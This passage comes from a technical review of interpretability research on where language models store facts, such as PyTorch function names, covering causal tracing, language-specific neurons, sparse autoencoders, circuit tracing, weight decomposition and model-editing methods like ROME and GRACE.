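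Tracing a fact to a layer did not reliably predict whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, which the editing method usually changes, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts were traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, although editing methods usually change layers 4–9 and succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

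The edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in the results on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

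Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. They still think causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but not which weights to change. They worked only with short English statements and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

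Changing a fact by editing one part of a model is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location, and gives an example in which that edit seemed to be strong evidence for the location even though the localisation had clearly failed.

### Several routes to the same fact

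*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mismatch. The researchers looked for the set of layers that a model needs to get from a name to a fact about it. They call this set a *minimal path* if leaving out any layer stops the model from answering correctly.

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copy the activations for the name after a given layer into all later layers, which stops those layers from doing any further work on the name. The path ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in this example.

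They then look for layers below that point that the model doesn't need. They use a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence about Bill Gates. They send the output of each layer on the path straight to the next layer on the path, and give the layers in between activations from the Bill Gates run. If the model still answers "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. The search starts at the embeddings and always takes the longest jump that works. In the example, the first jump goes to layer 4, because a jump to layer 5 fails, and the next goes to layer 8.

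Hochman and colleagues ran this search on each of two models, using 2,000 prompts that the model had answered correctly with a single token. When they searched again without requiring the path to end as early as possible, they often found a different path to the same answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
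| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average layer at which the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the embeddings as a layer, so the main paths use about five transformer layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. For most facts, no single layer is enough. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen much better than Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths are unbroken runs of early layers.

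When Hochman and colleagues kept only the activation at the end of a path and replaced everything before it, Llama answered wrongly in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56 per cent. Earlier layers on the path had evidently also passed information to other positions in the prompt. The researchers also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of an alternative one. At least one such combination worked for 35.4 per cent of the prompts in Llama and 32.8 per cent in Qwen, so there are even more routes to the same fact.

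If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the rest of the knowledge is stored. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may explain Hase and colleagues' results, but they didn't test it by editing the layers on their paths.

The researchers acknowledge that their search has limits. It is *greedy*, meaning it takes the longest jump available at each step and never goes back to try another, so it can miss valid paths. It also used only two end points for each fact. The share of facts found to have an alternative path is therefore a lower bound. It is unclear whether the models use these paths in normal runs. The paths appear when researchers interfere with the activations, and they could be leftovers from training with no role in ordinary answers.

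The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with a copy of the last path layer's output instead of the Bill Gates activations, path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93.

All of these prompts are about general facts, such as mother tongues, continents and company headquarters. None is about code, so the default value of an argument may not take a path of similar length.

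Researchers still use the idea that lower and middle feed-forward layers support facts, but more cautiously. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a hypothesis to test rather than a strict division of the model. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) adds that even if researchers know where a model keeps its knowledge, they still have to explain how the model gets from a question to that knowledge.

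### Neurons for one programming language

Studies of code have mostly looked for something larger than a fact. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, searched CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that respond to particular programming languages. They gave the models up to 50,000 files in each of 11 languages, plus English Wikipedia articles, and counted how often each neuron was active. From these counts they calculated an entropy for every neuron:

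$$H = -\sum_{z} p_z \log p_z$$

Here $p_z$ is the neuron's rate of activity on language $z$, divided by the sum of its rates on all 12 languages. A neuron equally active on all of them has an entropy of about 2.48, and one active only on Rust has an entropy of zero. Kargaran and colleagues selected neurons with low entropy, set their activations to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

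In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off one language's neurons usually harmed that language most. Java and C# were exceptions, because their neurons also mattered for other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, the method worked clearly only for English. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's code-heavy training made its neurons more widely shared.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) applied the same entropy method to Llama 3.1 8B and got worse results. Its test was more demanding, giving the model three attempts to write a program that passed all the checks. Switching off the supposed C++ neurons lowered the C++ score by only 3.6 per cent, and switching off the JavaScript neurons raised the JavaScript score by 15 per cent. Evidently, a neuron can be active mostly on one language without being important for writing it.

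Their own score takes this into account. For neuron $n$ and language $L$, it is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(n, L) = \text{average over programs } s \text{ in } L \text{ of } \; |a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|$$

A neuron's score combines the strength of its activation with how much the model's prediction error would change if that activation changed slightly. A neuron therefore scores high only when it is active and also affects the prediction. To count as specific to a language, its score for that language must be at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and it must be among the top 1 per cent of neurons.

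The clearest result is for Go, a language from Google. Yin and colleagues found 315 Go neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.023 per cent of the total. Switching them off cut the share of Go problems the model solved from 34.8 to 4.3 per cent, while the share of Python problems it solved fell only from 46.3 to 44.5 per cent. When 315 random neurons were switched off instead, the model still solved 32.9 per cent of the Go problems.

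Other languages were harder to separate. Switching off Llama's 4,656 Python neurons lowered its Python score from 46.3 to 7.9 per cent, but also lowered its JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model, switching off the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the languages. Some of the damage was also not specific to a language's neurons. Switching off 2,290 random neurons in Llama lowered its C++ score from 47.6 to 31.1 per cent, compared with 6.7 when the same number of C++ neurons were switched off.

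### Disagreement about shared layers

Yin and colleagues also looked for *concept layers*, where activations depend more on what the program does than on its language or variable names. They compared each program's activations with those for a copy that had random variable names, and with those for solutions to the same problem in other languages. They measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They also trained a simple classifier for each layer to predict every token's grammatical role from its activations. In layers 8–15 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 31–43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, similarity was high and the classifiers predicted grammatical roles poorly.

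Because both teams studied Llama 3.1 8B, it is possible to compare their results directly:

| What the researchers looked for | Study | Layers of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that prefer one or a few languages | Kargaran and colleagues | Mostly 0–4, then 18–22 |
| Neurons that belong to only one language | Kargaran and colleagues | Mostly 29–31 |
| High similarity between solutions in different languages | Yin and colleagues | 8–15 |
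| Correct matching of code with its translation | Kargaran and colleagues | Improves almost to the last layer |
| Poorest reading of grammatical roles | Yin and colleagues | Around 9 |

Some of the disagreement comes from different measures. Yin and colleagues average the similarity between matching programs, while Kargaran and colleagues count how often a piece of code is more similar to its own translation than to any other piece. A layer can score well on one measure and not on the other. Both teams agree that the top layers matter for producing text in a particular language. In the lower layers, Yin and colleagues emphasise syntax that differs between languages. Kargaran and colleagues describe these layers as mostly general, even though most of the language-specific neurons they identify are there.

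Similarity scores can also mislead. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) compared three code models' representations of random pairs of programs and found average cosine similarities between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer. A high score therefore means little unless researchers first subtract what the representations of all programs have in common. Program length also distorts the scores. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust, and languages whose solutions differed more in length tended to look less similar.

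After correcting for both problems, Diera and colleagues found groups of related languages but no central one, whereas Kargaran and colleagues had found that C# matched the others best. The correction does not overturn the finding that languages share middle layers. Diera and colleagues chose the middle of each model for their comparison, and further checks supported that choice. But the exact boundaries of a band such as layers 8–15 are somewhat uncertain when they rest on uncorrected similarities.

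Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, avoid this problem by changing activations and checking the programs that result. Their idea is that the activations for a programming task are roughly a sum of separate parts:

$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_{\text{function}} + Z_{\text{language}} + Z_{\text{strategy}}$$

The function is what the program computes, such as the sum of a number's digits. The strategy is how it computes it, such as with a loop or with recursion (code that calls itself). If the formula holds, the difference between "sum the digits" and "multiply the digits" should be the same list of numbers in every language. Researchers could then measure that difference in other languages, add it to a Java prompt that asks for the sum, and get a Java program that computes the product.

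For this test, each prompt had a description of the task followed by a standard ending. After the model read the whole prompt, the team blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from the activations at the ending. Of 26 models, the strongest coders still did this reasonably well. The changes worked in the three best models (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) and in RWKV7, which has a different design. The team could also combine a function and a language from separate prompts, but adding the strategy was much harder. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect.

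This is good evidence that current models reuse an internal representation of a computation across languages. The team places this representation in the middle layers. The tests covered only four tasks, which the team chose because the models could solve them without seeing the description. The prompts also used identical wording for each function, which probably raised the success rate. Models that failed the test may have similar representations elsewhere.

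### A language is not a signature

The "functions" in that experiment are computations, not library functions. A model may represent singular value decomposition in much the same way for several programming languages and still write `torch.svd` instead of `torch.linalg.svd`. The correct name, argument order and default value of `full_matrices` are conventions of one library, and sometimes of one version.

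The neuron studies don't locate facts this specific either. Without its Python neurons, Llama 3.1 8B would probably fail to call `torch.linalg.svd` correctly, but it would fail at most other Python too. None of these code studies looked for the signature of a single library function. They do support the claim that researchers can find neurons that matter more for one language than another, and activations that represent a broad computation.

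Causal tracing could in principle go further, but function signatures are hard to test this way. Suppose the prompt asks for the default value of `full_matrices` in `torch.linalg.svd`. The answer is True, and the only plausible alternative is False. A model might still answer True after noise has hidden the function's name, so there would be no lost answer to restore. The method of Hochman and colleagues would need a second function with the same number of tokens and a different answer to the same question, and there may not be one. Tracing a whole signature would also require separate tests for the name, each argument and the form of the result.

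Code completion is harder still. In the `svd_basis` example, the prompt stops before the function's name, so there is no subject to hide. The clues are spread over the variable names and the surrounding lines.

Lin and colleagues study individual library functions, but they try to edit a model's knowledge of them rather than locate it. Given what Hase and colleagues found, a successful edit to `torch.svd` wouldn't show where the model had stored the old name.

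## Can a model's internals be translated into readable form?

Localisation starts with one fact and looks for it inside the model. Some researchers instead split a model's activations or weights into parts without choosing a fact first, then try to describe in words what each part does. If this worked completely, a developer could search a list of the parts for `torch.linalg.svd` and read what the model has stored about it. Researchers have partly explained some individual outputs, mostly of small models, but nobody has produced such a list.

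### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to label because models seem to keep features in superposition, with each feature spread over many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction counts as one feature. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used such dictionaries to study Python programs. The formulas are

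$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $a$ records how strongly each feature is present, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from those features. The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. In this study, $a$ was eight times as long as $x$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

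$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features in use, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each one. Without this penalty, the network could copy its input.

For example, suppose the dictionary has a direction $(1, 0)$ that means "this is Python", a direction $(0, 1)$ that means "this variable is a matrix", and a third direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ can be written exactly as 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or as the third direction alone, with a penalty of $\lambda$. Training favours the description with the smaller penalty, a single feature for "matrix in Python code", even if the model itself computed the two general features separately, because the objective does not measure which description matches the model's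 own calculation.

### How features get labels

Training produces directions without names, so researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what those passages have in common. Grindrod (2026) drew a random sample of such labels for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. One feature responds to references to air conditioning, another to the `namespace` keyword in code, and a third to structured comments in code documentation.

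A feature's label can be wrong. Grindrod also looked at the features that a smaller model activates on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One feature's label mentions physical actions that involve force or effort, which hardly fits. The feature seems to respond more narrowly to verbs used with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", judging by the passages that activate it most strongly.

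Even an accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead used the weights to calculate which output tokens each feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as semantic if its ten most favoured tokens were spelled alike, the model represented those tokens similarly, and the feature's effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests. The exact shares mean little, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one chosen layer. But the features that passed did have the predicted effect. When they were paired with comparable features that had failed, removing the passing feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the failing one in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on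 the layer and model.

A feature that fails these tests may still be useful, for example by influencing where attention draws information from. A feature that promotes little more than variants of one word, such as `svd` and `SVD`, could pass easily without containing anything about the order of the function's results.

Other tools train a language model to describe activations directly in words, without a dictionary. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) note that such tools, including activation oracles, mainly describe the information in the activations and don't explain which weights produced it. Because a language model generates these descriptions, researchers have to check them by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as described.

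### Problems with the dictionaries

Because training penalizes each active feature, specific features tend to replace general ones in the cases both cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word has absorbed part of its role. Similarly, a feature for deprecated functions may not respond to every deprecated function. Features also split as dictionaries grow. This is helpful if a feature for "bank" becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks, but not if it becomes several features that only detect the word.

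Repeating the training with the same data and design but different random starting values can produce a different dictionary, and often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common, clear features are more stable than rare ones, so a feature for a rarely used argument of a library function may not reappear. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate.

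The reconstruction also leaves out part of the model's activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 would have after about 10 per cent of its training. The part left out has no labels, and it evidently matters for prediction.

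When researchers already know what they are looking for, a *probe* is often a better tool than a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, such as those from correct and incorrect programs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends such supervised methods for targeted questions and sparse autoencoders for exploration.

### Looking for correctness in Python programs

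Tahimic and Cheng asked whether Gemma-2-2B represents the correctness of its own code. They used MBPP, a set of 1,000 short Python problems with three tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. The model solved 29.9 per cent of the problems. They recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it had written any code, then searched all 26 layers for the features that best separated the problems it went on to solve from those it failed.

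They report an F1 score of 0.821 for the feature that predicted wrong programs and 0.504 for the one that predicted correct programs. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged programs that really belong to the category, with *recall*, the share of the category that gets flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness. They suggest using the error feature as an alarm, but its F1 of 0.82 is no better than that of an alarm that goes off for every program. About 70 per cent of the programs were wrong, so such an alarm would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.70, which also gives an F1 of 0.82.

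| Programs to detect | F1 of the feature | F1 of flagging every program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, original model | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| Correct, original model | 0.504 | 0.46 |
| Wrong, after further training on instructions | 0.772 | 0.76 |

The last column assumes that the test problems failed at the same rate as the whole set. If so, the error feature barely improves on the base rate, and the feature for correct programs improves on it slightly more. Another measure, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was about 0.6 for both features, where 0.5 is guessing, so both contain a weak signal. The F1 for errors rose to 0.986 when Tahimic and Cheng made the model's output more random, probably because nearly all the programs were then wrong.

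They also tested whether features influence the code, using two other features that were active mostly for one kind of program. Adding the direction associated with correct programs to the activations fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs. One of the fixed programs was a function meant to count the characters in a string, which had returned zero for every character. The same change broke 14.66 per cent of the correct programs. In 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 programs and break about 44.

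Tahimic and Cheng therefore propose making the change only when the error feature predicts a failure. But with a reported precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985, the feature would also flag almost all of the correct programs, so this would hardly help.

Removing the direction had a much larger effect. When Tahimic and Cheng altered the weights so that the model could no longer write this direction into its activations, 83.6 per cent of the correct programs broke, compared with 19.0 per cent when they removed an unrelated direction. Many of the broken outputs were empty or contained only comments. The direction is necessary for writing code in this setting, but this doesn't show that it represents correctness. The tokens it promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment marks, so it may have more to do with starting a program than with making it correct.

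### Circuit tracing

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *circuit tracing*, a method for following features through a whole model. It uses *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so their features describe a step in the calculation. The researchers run a prompt and draw a graph of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Grindrod describes the graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for capitals and states lead to one for Texas, which raises the probability of "Austin".

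The graph applies only to that prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers must recalculate the contributions for every prompt to get a clear graph. They add that the method doesn't fully explain why attention moves information from one position to another. This would be a serious gap for code, where the next function name often depends on an import or a variable many lines earlier.

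### Splitting the weights

Transcoders imitate what a layer does, but the model's own weights may do it differently. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The vector $v_c$ determines which activations the part responds to, and $u_c$ determines what it adds to the output. Each part is a *rank-one* matrix, like the matrix that stores a single fact in a linear associative memory. In both cases, many different sets of parts add up to the same matrix.

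*Adversarial parameter decomposition* narrows the choice of parts by adding two requirements. As few parts as possible should matter for any given input, and removing the others should leave the output unchanged. A helper network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. Training then multiplies the part by a number between $g$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be partly or completely removed. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to damage the output as much as possible, which is why the method is called adversarial.

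The worst case matters because parts can mask one another's effects. If two parts cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a simpler test. But removing either one alone would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 weight matrices into parts, leaving out the embeddings and the final output matrix. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. With only the important parts kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so this decomposition also leaves out a good deal. A short search for damaging removals had fairly little effect, but a longer one found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changed the output drastically.

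One of their examples is closing a bracket. After `< u , v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed various parts from the original model to see which ones it needed:

| Parts removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One part of the feed-forward layer in layer 3 | 0.243 |
| One part of the feed-forward layer in layer 4 | 0.158 |
| Both of these parts | 0.046 |
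| The selected parts that write attention's output in layer 2 | 0.015 |
| The selected parts that write attention's output in layer 3 | 0.02 |

Without the two feed-forward parts, the model still predicted a closing symbol but not which one, giving more probability to others such as `)`. Removing attention's output in layer 3 had a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that attention carries information about the opening `<` forward to the position of `v`, and that the feed-forward parts help select the matching symbol.

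The size of Bushnaq and colleagues' full explanation depends on how strictly they test it. When they simply switched off the parts marked as unimportant, the remaining 14 were enough to predict `>`. That explanation failed when an optimiser chose the removals, and one that passed this stricter test needed 158 parts. The 14-part version shows some of the main connections but leaves out most of the computation. Even the 158-part version mainly traces the flow of information, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it doesn't yet explain how the parts interact.

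Cao and colleagues have since applied a related method to Qwen3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They train the parts of each weight matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, rather than judging them by the model's final output, and link each part to a feature in the activations. To test the parts, they gave a language model five text examples, four that activated one part and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded for 57 per cent of the parts from the new method and 22 per cent of those from adversarial decomposition, where guessing would give 20 per cent. A variant based on transcoders scored slightly higher than the new method, at 60 per cent.

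In Qwen3-8B, however, Cao and colleagues split only one matrix, the attention output matrix of one layer. The only whole model they decomposed was the older GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 parts. They also left out the removal tests, which gave mixed or worse results in their experiments. Their scores show that the text examples for each part have something in common, but not that the other parts can be removed safely. Bushnaq and colleagues consider safe removal essential for a faithful explanation.

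### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI has tried changing the model instead of the tools used to inspect it. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a feature over many neurons.

They tested these models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers and looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected components, that could do each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. An early feed-forward layer contains one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention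 head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

In another task, the model has to continue a variable called `current` with `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program created it, as `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The circuit mainly shows how the model tracks a variable's type, which it can read from the prompt, though this comes close to knowledge of an API because `.add` is a method of Python's sets.

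A good explanation of a model should predict its mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that the model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, which makes the approach impractical for the models that programmers use. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They have started to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, with some success on simple tasks.

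Even in a sparse model, most individual weights are hard to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single feed-forward weights to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, using conditions such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test the best function, they restored the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't. The function passed if the first run recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, the second recovered at most 25 per cent, and the function applied to no more than half of the text.

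| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. For Pythia, nearly all the descriptions that seemed to work failed on new text, which is a good reason to distrust labels untested on new text. The descriptions that passed specify when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

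### Are there separate items to read?

All these methods assume that a model has parts that can be described separately. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, since a network without such parts couldn't be split into them. Gao and colleagues think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Grindrod approaches the question through *holism* about meaning, the view that expressions get their meaning from their relations to other expressions. Language models seem to fit this view because they learn from the contexts in which words appear and place words with similar meanings close together. The closeness of "king" to "queen" and "prince" would then represent its meaning, and its location would mean nothing by itself.

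Sparse autoencoders suggest an alternative, in which "king" is a combination of features such as royal and masculine. One argument for this is that an autoencoder can rebuild the activations by adding features together, so the features must be parts of the activations. Grindrod responds with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the columns would be interchangeable and you could rebuild the words from them, but the columns wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings.

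Grindrod adds that the features researchers find are often too specific to serve as building blocks. For "growing", most of the contribution came from the feature for forms of "grow". The largest dictionaries have tens of millions of features, far more than the number of words in a model's vocabulary. He concludes that the holistic picture still holds, as long as the features are countable. His claim is about how language models represent meaning, and he doesn't claim that human language must work the same way.

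A fact about code can also depend on its relations to other things. For example, "the default is True" is useless without the argument, function and library version it belongs to. A model could still have a single mechanism that combines these. Finding out whether it does requires studying cause and effect inside the model, because breaking the fact's meaning into parts can't show how the model processes it.

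Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. A program with a database entry for the capital of France has explicit knowledge, because someone can read the entry. A system that behaves as if it followed a rule conforms to the rule, but its behaviour reveals little about what happens inside. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs might rely on their ears or their pupils. *Tacit knowledge*, a term Budding takes from the philosopher Martin Davies, lies between the two. A structure inside the system causes the behaviour, but nobody can simply read it like a database entry.

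Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- The inputs and outputs must represent something, as words do.
- Inputs about the same fact must go through the same internal mechanism, which he calls a *causal common factor*.
- Those inputs must share a property that brings them to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition, because the same word produces different activations in different contexts. Budding relaxes this condition to require only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. For the second condition, she relies on editing experiments by Meng and colleagues, in which changing a fact for one prompt usually changed the model's answers to paraphrases of that prompt and left most other facts unchanged.

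She calls this evidence preliminary. The edits didn't always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues also found that edits in other places worked about as well. A mechanism may also be spread over several layers.

The idea leads to a test for library knowledge. If a model has tacit knowledge that `torch.linalg.svd` replaces `torch.svd`, a single change to its internals should affect its answers to direct questions, its code completions and its explanations of old programs. If the answers change but the completions stay the same, the model has at least two separate pieces of knowledge for what the documentation states as one fact. None of the researchers above ran this test.

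### One output or everything the model knows

Finding the reasons for one output is much easier than listing what a model has learned. Given the weights and a suitable set of features, a researcher could trace why a model continued `svd_basis` with `torch.svd`. The trace might show that older-looking code around the call made the old name more likely. It would not show whether the model has learned what `full_matrices` does, because that knowledge doesn't affect which name the model outputs.

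Researchers can't explain a whole model just by collecting such explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a made-up part for each passage in the training text that reproduces the model's output on that passage alone. Each explanation would look perfect, but together they would form a lookup table that doesn't show how the model works or what it does with new text. Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial removals to try to rule out such parts, requiring that the parts used for one passage don't interfere with another. They don't yet know how strict these tests must be for explanations of single outputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model.

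Labour is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, even though they used small models and chose the tasks for their apparent simplicity. A list for a large model would need automatic labels, which can contain errors.

The list would also depend on the text that researchers run through the model, since a sparse autoencoder learns features only from the activations it receives. If none of the text uses a particular PyTorch function, nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn a feature for it, whatever the model's weights contain. A researcher who wanted a complete list for PyTorch would therefore have to supply code that uses every function in the library.

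## Can one fact about a library be corrected inside the model?

Nobody can yet list everything a model knows about PyTorch, but researchers can try to change one piece and see what else changes. *Model editing* means altering a model's weights, or attaching a small memory to the model, so that it gives a new answer without retraining. If a model stored the fact that `torch.linalg.svd` replaced `torch.svd` separately from its other knowledge, one edit would correct every program it writes that needs the function and leave all other output unchanged. The further real edits fall short of this, the harder the fact is to separate from the model's other knowledge, at least with present methods.

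### Four ways to make an edit

*Locate-then-edit* methods treat a feed-forward layer as an associative memory and calculate the change it needs. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published together with causal tracing. It changes one matrix $W$, the part of the layer that holds the values. For a fact about the Space Needle, the key $k_*$ is the list of activations that reaches this matrix at the last token of the name. ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then replaces $W$ with

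$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over many keys from ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Of all the matrices that do this, $\hat W$ changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, but it still changes them for keys that overlap with $k_*$. In the earlier three-fact memory, this formula stores the new answer to fact 3 perfectly, but fact 1 then returns that answer too.

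Three other methods build on ROME. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. PMET calculates its target from the feed-forward layer's output, without the contribution of attention. AlphaEdit allows changes only in directions that the keys of other facts don't use.

*Limited fine-tuning* is ordinary training on the new fact with a limit on how much the model can change. FT-L trains part of one layer and caps the size of the change. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns and the shorter side of each thin matrix is 8, training adjusts about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. AdaLoRA assigns more of these adjustable numbers to the layers where they matter most.

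*External memory* does not change the model's weights. GRACE saves the activation that a prompt produces at one layer and a replacement for that layer's output. When a later prompt produces an activation close enough to the saved one, GRACE swaps in the replacement. A-GRACE adds a small network that places reworded prompts near the original.

*Learned editors* use a second network, trained on many example edits, to predict the weight changes. One of them, MALMEN, computes a single change that suits several facts at once, because separate changes can cancel out when added together.

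### What an edit has to get right

Lin and colleagues judge edits by four criteria. For `torch.svd`, the tests look like this:

| Criterion | Prompt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | `svd_basis`, the unfinished function used for the edit | `torch.linalg.svd` |
| Generalisation | The same function reworded, with `points` renamed to `data_points` | `torch.linalg.svd` |
| Portability | `PCA`, a different function for which the model also wrote `torch.svd` | `torch.linalg.svd` |
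| Specificity | Similar-looking code that needs neither function | Whatever the model wrote before the edit |

An edit that only changes the model's answer to the exact prompt used to make it passes the first test but fails the second and third. The last test is needed to detect an edit that makes the model write `torch.linalg.svd` everywhere, because that edit passes the first three.

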